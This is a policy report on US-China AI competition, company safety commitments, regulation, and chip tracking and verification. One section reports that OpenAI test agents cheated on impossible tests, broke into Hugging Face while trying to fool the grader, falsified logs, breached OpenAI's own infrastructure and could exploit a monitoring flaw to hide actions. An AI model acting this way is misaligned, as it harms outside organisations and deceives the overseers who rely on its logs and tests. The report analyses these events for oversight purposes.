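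Chip controls are China's main grievance. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington sees the controls as a sensible precaution against a rival it can't trust, but they make American talk of shared risks harder for Beijing to believe, because Beijing sees them as evidence that the Americans mean to win.

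Each government also thinks the other country's AI products are dangerous. Bessent said in November that AI attacks come from Chinese models. Xiao writes that a Chinese government database of software flaws had earlier listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and that the technology company Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

Trump said in September that the United States was leading "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years. In November Bessent said that Chinese chips were "probably many years behind".

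The gap between American and Chinese models may be smaller than Trump says. Xiao writes that the release of Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley because it showed how close Chinese open models, which anyone can download, had come to the best American ones. The Associated Press reported in September that Chinese models had made major advances and were gaining users among American companies.

The American lead in computing power is easier to see. American companies have cutting-edge chips and are quickly adding data centres, while US-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips out of China. In November the best chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier product from the American company Nvidia. The Straits Times reported Bessent as saying that the Chinese were ordering few of them as they tried to build their own.

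The full gap between American and Chinese models is hard to measure because comparisons of released models miss those that American companies hold back. In July, the US government was still restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users. If Chinese companies have kept up partly by copying, they may find it easier to follow American companies than to overtake them.

American officials can find encouragement in chips, and Chinese officials in how quickly their companies match each American model. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was getting the upper hand. McGuire, however, judges that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks (VOA).

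A leader and a close follower can both refuse a limit, the leader because it would give up the chance to pull further ahead and the follower because it would make its inferiority permanent. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 and losing it nothing, racing sets each side back 1 whether it wins or loses, and the two could agree to divide the 10 instead. If the Americans put their chance of winning at 80 percent, they expect 7 from racing. If the Chinese put theirs at 50 percent, they expect 4. A deal would have to provide at least 11 to satisfy both, but there are only 10 to divide.

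If both had put the American chance at 80 percent, the Chinese would expect only 1 from racing, and several deals would leave both sides better off. But when both governments are confident, there may be no agreement that both prefer to racing, which qualifies Coe and Vaynman's point that even a confident government should prefer some agreement to an expensive race. Better inspections would not help, because neither side in this example is worried about cheating. A deal would become possible only if the cost of racing rose above 1.5 for each side. That cost includes any risk of disaster for both countries, so a deal may depend as much on how seriously they take the danger as on who they think is ahead.

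The size of a lead matters less than what the leading government thinks it can do with that lead. A lead of one or two years is far shorter than the 20 years that Groves expected in 1945, and a country that saw its rival about to catch up might want to reach a deal first. But Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins". If the race will soon end with one winner, a one-year lead may be enough. Trump used the American lead to explain why he didn't want closer cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

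### Cooperation without trust

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, shares most of the sceptics' views. He thinks trust is unrealistic and binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would share some of what they learn. He thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to use a technique that, for example, makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

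He does not expect American officials to take the Chinese at their word, but he thinks experts who spend hours discussing how to test for a danger can usually tell whether the other side has thought about it seriously. This is weaker than verification, since a country can understand a risk and still ignore it. But it may correct the assumption that the other side has no safeguards, an assumption that pushes people in a trust dilemma towards racing.

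Sheehan also disputes that regulation would let China win the AI race. Over the previous four years, he writes, China had introduced the world's most extensive AI rules, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing its companies. If so, the United States could adopt some safety rules alone without losing much of its lead. But parallel action works only for measures that a country would want anyway. It can't produce a slowdown if each government thinks that slowing down alone would be dangerous, and Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough.

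Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, also wants practical cooperation alongside competition. She would start with cooperation against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and suggests that the two governments identify critical infrastructure that nobody should attack and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. She also proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly to address failures of advanced models. She criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for not having publicly explained what it wanted from the talks.

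Xiao and Sheehan disagree a little about chips. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for looser export controls. Xiao does not ask for that exchange, but she argued in September that governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The Commerce Department's November rules went against this advice, but the presidents still met. Such restrictions therefore don't necessarily stop talks, though they may well make the talks less frank.

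### What the incident channel needs

The emergency line could be useful even if each government thinks the other is lying about everything else. Xiao describes a case in which an AI system malfunctions and attacks something in the other country, whose government has little time to decide whether the attack was deliberate. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done (VOA). Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government that found falsified logs on its own systems would reasonably suspect a foreign intelligence service.

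The country where the attack started would then have its own reason to call, because it would want the victim to know that the attack was an accident. A country that attacked on purpose could also call to apologise, but an early warning that helps the victim stop the attack would be harder to fake, because the attacker would give up what it hoped to gain.

A government can only share information it has, and the company that built the agent will usually learn of an incident first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would therefore need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to handle the reports. Bessent has stressed that the companies are responsible for what their agents do. Making them liable might encourage them to be careful, but it could also give them a reason not to disclose incidents, so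 a duty to report would still be necessary.

The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents justify a call. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a Chinese website and did no damage would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warnings, but also many more of them, and officials might stop paying attention. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both countries' leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

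Reporting an accident may also reveal what a secret model can do, or a weakness the other country could exploit. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information. Military and intelligence agencies would probably want an exemption, as they have had from other AI rules. Each country could partly check the other's reporting, because it would sometimes trace an attack on its own networks to a system in the other country whose owners had given no warning. It would have no such evidence of near misses in the other's laboratories, though these could give the earliest warning.

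## Whether AI companies keep to safety rules and promises

A government that promises to warn another country about AI accidents can do so only if the companies responsible tell it about them. Most other promises about AI also depend on what a government knows about its companies and can make them do. For example, a president who assured Beijing that no American laboratory would train a certain kind of model would have to know what the laboratories were training and have the power to stop them.

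Governments and competitors have different reasons to distrust an AI company. Its own government may think it is hiding dangers to protect its business. A rival government may see it as an arm of the state that could secretly continue work the state has publicly given up. Other companies may expect it to use an agreed slowdown to overtake them. Inspectors might reassure the company's own government, but a rival government would also have to trust the inspectors, and competitors would want to know that everyone faced the same rules.

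Americans who oppose a treaty say that Chinese companies do what the Communist Party tells them. Chinese officials could reply that in February 2026 Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the Pentagon. Anthropic refused and went to court, which a company controlled by the state would be unlikely to do. But this independence is also a problem for a treaty, because a company that can defy the Pentagon could defy a limit the president had agreed with China, unless Congress had made it law.

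### What companies promised and what they disclosed

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, for example, to have their models tested for dangers and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

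The researchers could count only what companies had published, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its models. But a foreign government reading the same documents could not have told which companies were careful.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another group of 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. By late 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored these between 8 and 35 percent on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The test was strict, since a company that copied the best practice from every framework would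 still have scored only 52 percent. But most companies had not said what capability would make them pause development, so nobody can tell whether they are keeping their promise not to develop models that are too risky.

The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies on their wider safety practices in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta and xAI got a D, as did the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Alibaba, also Chinese, got a D−. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, its grades suggest that nationality is a poor guide to a company's safety practices, because two of the American companies did about as badly as the Chinese ones.

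### The laws that replaced promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of these promises legally binding. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report certain serious incidents within 15 days, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

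The law does not require an outside auditor, so the state depends mostly on what companies report and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects. Companies must report serious incidents, but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company might reasonably conclude that it does not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

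In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards its own framework called for. OpenAI disputed this. A law that holds companies to rules they write themselves is likely to lead to such disputes, and it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act's binding rules on general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They also report serious incidents and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. Meta refused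 to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code gives officials more information than the public gets, but that information still comes mainly from the companies' own reports.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They also attacked Hugging Face while trying to learn how to fool the grading system. People outside OpenAI learned about the cheating and the attack in stages.

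| When | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| June and July 2026 | Agents were already misusing other organisations' systems, and OpenAI ignored or missed the signs, California alleges |
| July | Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack, days after it happened |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 29 July to mid-August | Three outside researchers studied the agents' logs at OpenAI's offices |
| 26 August | The researchers published their findings, and OpenAI published its own report |
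| By 16 November | OpenAI had told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

The victim noticed before OpenAI or any regulator did. If the agents had attacked an organisation with weaker defences, or stayed inside OpenAI's own network, it is unclear when anyone outside the company would have heard about what they had done.

The outside researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, another safety group. OpenAI had invited them and set the terms, which The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes. The researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They could examine only some of the agents' activity in the week of the attack,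 although the episode lasted about two months.

Those limits affected what the researchers found. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team's view of the incident changed a lot over the six days, and that it understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had sent the researchers home after two days, as it first planned, they would presumably have published a less accurate account. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, was more worried by a separate episode in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. He thought the week the researchers studied was arguably not the most important part.

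The researchers also had far too much to read. OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts, so they used AI models to analyse them, including one that had taken part in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said this analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. The team noticed no cases of the model lying, but said it might have missed some. Chemical plant inspectors do not have to rely on the plant's own products to read their instruments. This problem will probably get worse as laboratories run more agents.

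In a separate review between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how well OpenAI monitors its own agents. The researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also estimated that the monitoring system could cover only about 75 to 94 percent of the relevant agent traffic, according to *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. OpenAI therefore could not have given a complete account of what its agents were doing.

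OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

In one respect, OpenAI has a better record than most companies. It let critics in when no law required it to, and it supported publication of findings that embarrassed it. Other developers had similar troubles. By May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their best internal models and to confidential information for that study. But METR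 can investigate only where companies let it in, and its researchers noted that their work depends on good relations with companies, which is unusual for an inspector.

### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while removing their safeguards and running them in an environment it knew was flawed. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about.

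OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out his company over a problem that every major laboratory had found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. No court has ruled on the allegations. The figure of 80 refers to losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed attacks on outsiders (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

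The state brought the case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant up to $200,000, which would not deter a company of this size. Courts may count violations differently, however. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could hurt the company much more.

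Other states have acted too. A coalition of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the kind of testing that led to the break-in until it could show it was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

California has a reason to be lenient with AI companies. They attracted most of the $366 billion of venture capital that came to the state in 2026, and half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, so governments can act against companies they depend on. But if the complaint is accurate, a prosecutor who could issue subpoenas still did not have a full list of incidents four months after the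 attack, and a foreign government would not have that power.

### Whether companies can slow down by themselves

The break-in changed the argument over the speed of AI development. People in the industry had already issued a letter about "pacing" at the end of July, according to guests on the ChinaTalk podcast. Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and a more capable swarm of agents could cause catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

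Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of permanent access as an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed at once to the first step, whatever other companies did.

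Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the essay the same day (Mok 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Altman said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying releases would be a much smaller concession than slowing research, because a company could hold back a product for a year and still use it to build the next one. Neither its competitors nor a foreign government would have much reason to feel safer.

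David Sacks, the Trump adviser who doubts that anyone could verify a deal with China, responded by asking why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). He had a point, since no law stops a company from training its next model more slowly. OpenAI said it had slowed some research after the break-in without waiting for anyone.

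Permission, however, does not give a company in a prisoner's dilemma a reason to slow down. With the payoffs used earlier for states, a company gets 5 if it races while the other slows down, 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that both slow down.

A government can use a fine to make slowing down the better choice, whatever the other company does. Suppose a company that races has a 30 percent chance of being caught and fined 8, so the expected fine is 2.4. If the other company slows down, racing is now worth 2.6, less than the 4 from slowing down too. If the other company races, racing is worth −0.4, less than the zero from slowing down alone. No state can fine another in this way, so a race between companies in one country is easier to stop than a race between countries.

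If the companies are in a trust dilemma instead, they need less help. Each would slow down if it believed the others would, so evaluators who could confirm this might be enough. Three of Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay on the day it appeared, which is some evidence that they prefer mutual restraint, but it is weak because they gave up nothing by posting a message. The companies might still need the government. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, so they may need permission to agree to slow down together, though any of them could slow down alone without it. This is probably what Amodei had in mind when he wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

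Sacks's argument works best against the company in the lead, which can slow down for a while without falling behind. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public. Karpf shares the worry about a commercial race but does not think the industry should police itself. Amodei wanted a slowdown that would not sacrifice "commercial advantage", so he was not offering to test how much of its lead Anthropic could lose without falling behind. Someone who believed the danger was as near as he described might be expected to offer more.

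Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier of AI. A speed limit on AI development requires a way to measure speed, and a company suspected of breaking the limit would dispute any measure that showed it going too fast.

### The White House accord

The government responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according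 to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the signatories to work out standards at regular meetings. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and test. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord goes beyond the White House commitments of 2023 by making outside checks on a company's safeguards a standing arrangement. But it contains no penalty, so a company that expected to gain from ignoring it would have no more reason to comply than before.

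### The fear of losing to China

Companies have also helped create the fear of falling behind China that makes governments reluctant to regulate them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen later made the same argument in an essay against AI safety regulation. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

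Some of these people stood to gain. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, a software company whose chief executive says America must "dominate" in AI, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay warning that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

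This shows that companies promoted the fear and profited from it, but not that they caused it or that it is wrong. American officials could read China's own 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Two administrations have also used the argument for opposite policies, Biden's to justify restricting chip exports and Trump's to justify looser rules at home. Transformer accepts that some people who make the argument have legitimate concerns, but says it may rest on misconceptions about China's aims.

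In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He believes this argument and also benefits from it, since his company sells AI, but it may still be correct. Peter Barnett, who has no product to sell, accepts part of the same reasoning. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that a state which slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Many companies conclude that they therefore need fewer rules, but Barnett concludes that governments need checks on each other.

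Barnett also lists the influence of AI companies among the factors that could weaken governments' ability to restrain AI. He thinks it could make states more likely to refuse international verification, but he classes it as reversible, unlike progress in algorithms. The lobbying may do the most harm abroad, because a Chinese official who reads that American companies want to win an AI war, and that the Pentagon is paying some of them, could understandably doubt that those companies would keep an American promise to hold back.

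### Putting evaluators inside the laboratories

On the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may talk to. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved.

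The terms are still better than nothing. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI may not remove a finding from the report just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee has said, Apollo can tell readers so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Amodei says Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

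The companies are cautious because they fear that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, The Straits Times reports. Inspectors of chemical plants would recognise this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, is unconvinced. She notes that safety inspectors get into nuclear and aircraft systems, although the makers of those systems care about intellectual property too. Unlike AI evaluators, those inspectors have a legal right of access, so a manufacturer cannot choose them or end their visit.

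Three proposals in Congress, none of them law as of early December 2026, would move AI in that direction. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
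| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways |

Approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the earlier signs if they had been looking at the right logs. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants to require companies to report such incidents. He told reporters that he could not know whether the break-in was unprecedented, because reporting was still voluntary.

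The SAFE AI Act would help most with promises the United States makes to other countries. It would give a president who agreed to a slowdown with China the legal power to limit how fast capabilities grow and officials on site to check whether companies obeyed, neither of which he would have now. China would still have to trust American evaluators' reports on American companies, much as foreign governments would have had to trust American tests of American chemical samples. But it could see that the law existed, that the officials had been hired and that courts were fining companies, all of which would be hard to fake.

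Chinese evaluators inside American laboratories would be more convincing to Beijing, but they could learn how to copy the models they were checking, and neither government seems likely to agree to such an exchange. Under Barnett's plan, each state would monitor its own companies and let other states verify the result, but the plan leaves open how much the foreign verifiers would need to see. Timing is also a problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress acted in January 2027, they would not take effect until mid-2028, well after the date by which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

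## Tracking AI chips and checking what data centres do

Evaluators inside a laboratory can examine only the computers they know about. A government that promised to limit the training of large models would also have to find out whether anyone was training one elsewhere. Most plans for detecting such training start with the specialised chips that AI runs on, because somebody has to make, ship and power them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide.

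Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, a rule that depends on knowing where the chips are. The rule tests how well a government can track its own companies' products, although it isn't an arms control agreement because China never accepted it.

### Counting the chips that reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. The researchers were 90 percent confident that the true figure lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and the highest would be more than half.

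The researchers combined two estimates of how many chips had been smuggled. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which described nearly 300,000 missing or allegedly diverted H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered this total because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that officials and journalists had detected about a quarter of the smuggling. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might handle. The two methods gave middle figures of 530,000 and 700,000.

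Other studies reached similar results. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, within a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the Center's figure and Epoch AI adapted the Center's method for its second estimate.

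Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could customs errors and differences in how the two countries classify goods.

### What the sellers and the government knew

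In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and diverted many of them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

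One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors did not charge the company.

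Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer inspected it that December. By then, if the allegations are right, the $510 million worth of servers had been in China for months. Checks sometimes work sooner. In a second case that March, Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its vetting and received no chips from it (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

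In another case, a mismatch between two chip counts raised suspicion. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000 or so. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but the Commerce Department did not add it to its list of restricted companies until 23 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

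The department also had an awkward relationship with Nvidia, whose chips it was looking for. A senior Commerce official gave the company's top lawyer permission to talk to enforcement staff about the Megaspeed investigation, according to a congressional summary described in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The staff told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

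The United States, whose companies design these chips, cannot say, at least in public, how many China has obtained illegally to within a factor of five. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) partly blames a lack of money, since the budget for enforcing export controls has fallen in real terms while the work has grown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot enforce its existing rules without something like the identity checks banks make on their customers.

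These failures show that a government can't assume it knows where its companies' products have gone. An American president who promised China a complete list of American-owned chips would need better records than the Commerce Department has had. Tracking chips may still be possible, because until recently nobody required them to report their location.

### Making chips report their location

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, aims to improve those records. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to check a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000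 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because networks also cause delays.

A week after the Super Micro charges became public, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0. That version required companies to watch for and report diverted chips, but not to install tracking technology or a remote off switch (ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*).

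By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the chip bill to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the chip bill would now have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It is not yet law, and Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* reports that the chip measures could lead to a confrontation with the president.

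Nvidia and other companies had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Days before Huang testified to Congress, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tool for confirming which chips they have and where they are. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small number for the industry, given that Broadcom, another American chipmaker, shipped roughly 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Epoch AI estimates.

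The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks are unreliable at scale and could give attackers a way in. It compares them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a government backdoor that Washington promoted in the 1990s until a researcher found a serious flaw in it. The comparison is strongest for a remote off switch, because an attacker who gained control of it could do enormous damage. A chip that only reports its identity and location gives an attacker less to exploit. But these reports would go to American officials, and China is very unlikely to let Washington run the system that tracks its chips under an arms control agreement.

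### How inspectors would check a limit on training

Knowing where every AI chip is would not reveal what the chips were computing. Daley sketches an agreement that would require this knowledge. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let monitors watch it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out in five steps what inspectors would have to establish.

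First, inspectors would count the chips. Few companies can make advanced ones, so inspectors could compare factory output with sales and with what owners declare. This would be easiest for chips made after an agreement began. Older chips would be harder to count in China, where restricted chips are sold legally on a grey market and officials may have no complete record of them. If American inspectors later found more chips than Beijing had declared, they couldn't easily tell whether it had lied or hadn't known about them. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reports the problem, because a government that reports a violation on its own territory probably isn't behind it, while one that should have noticed but said nothing may be responsible.

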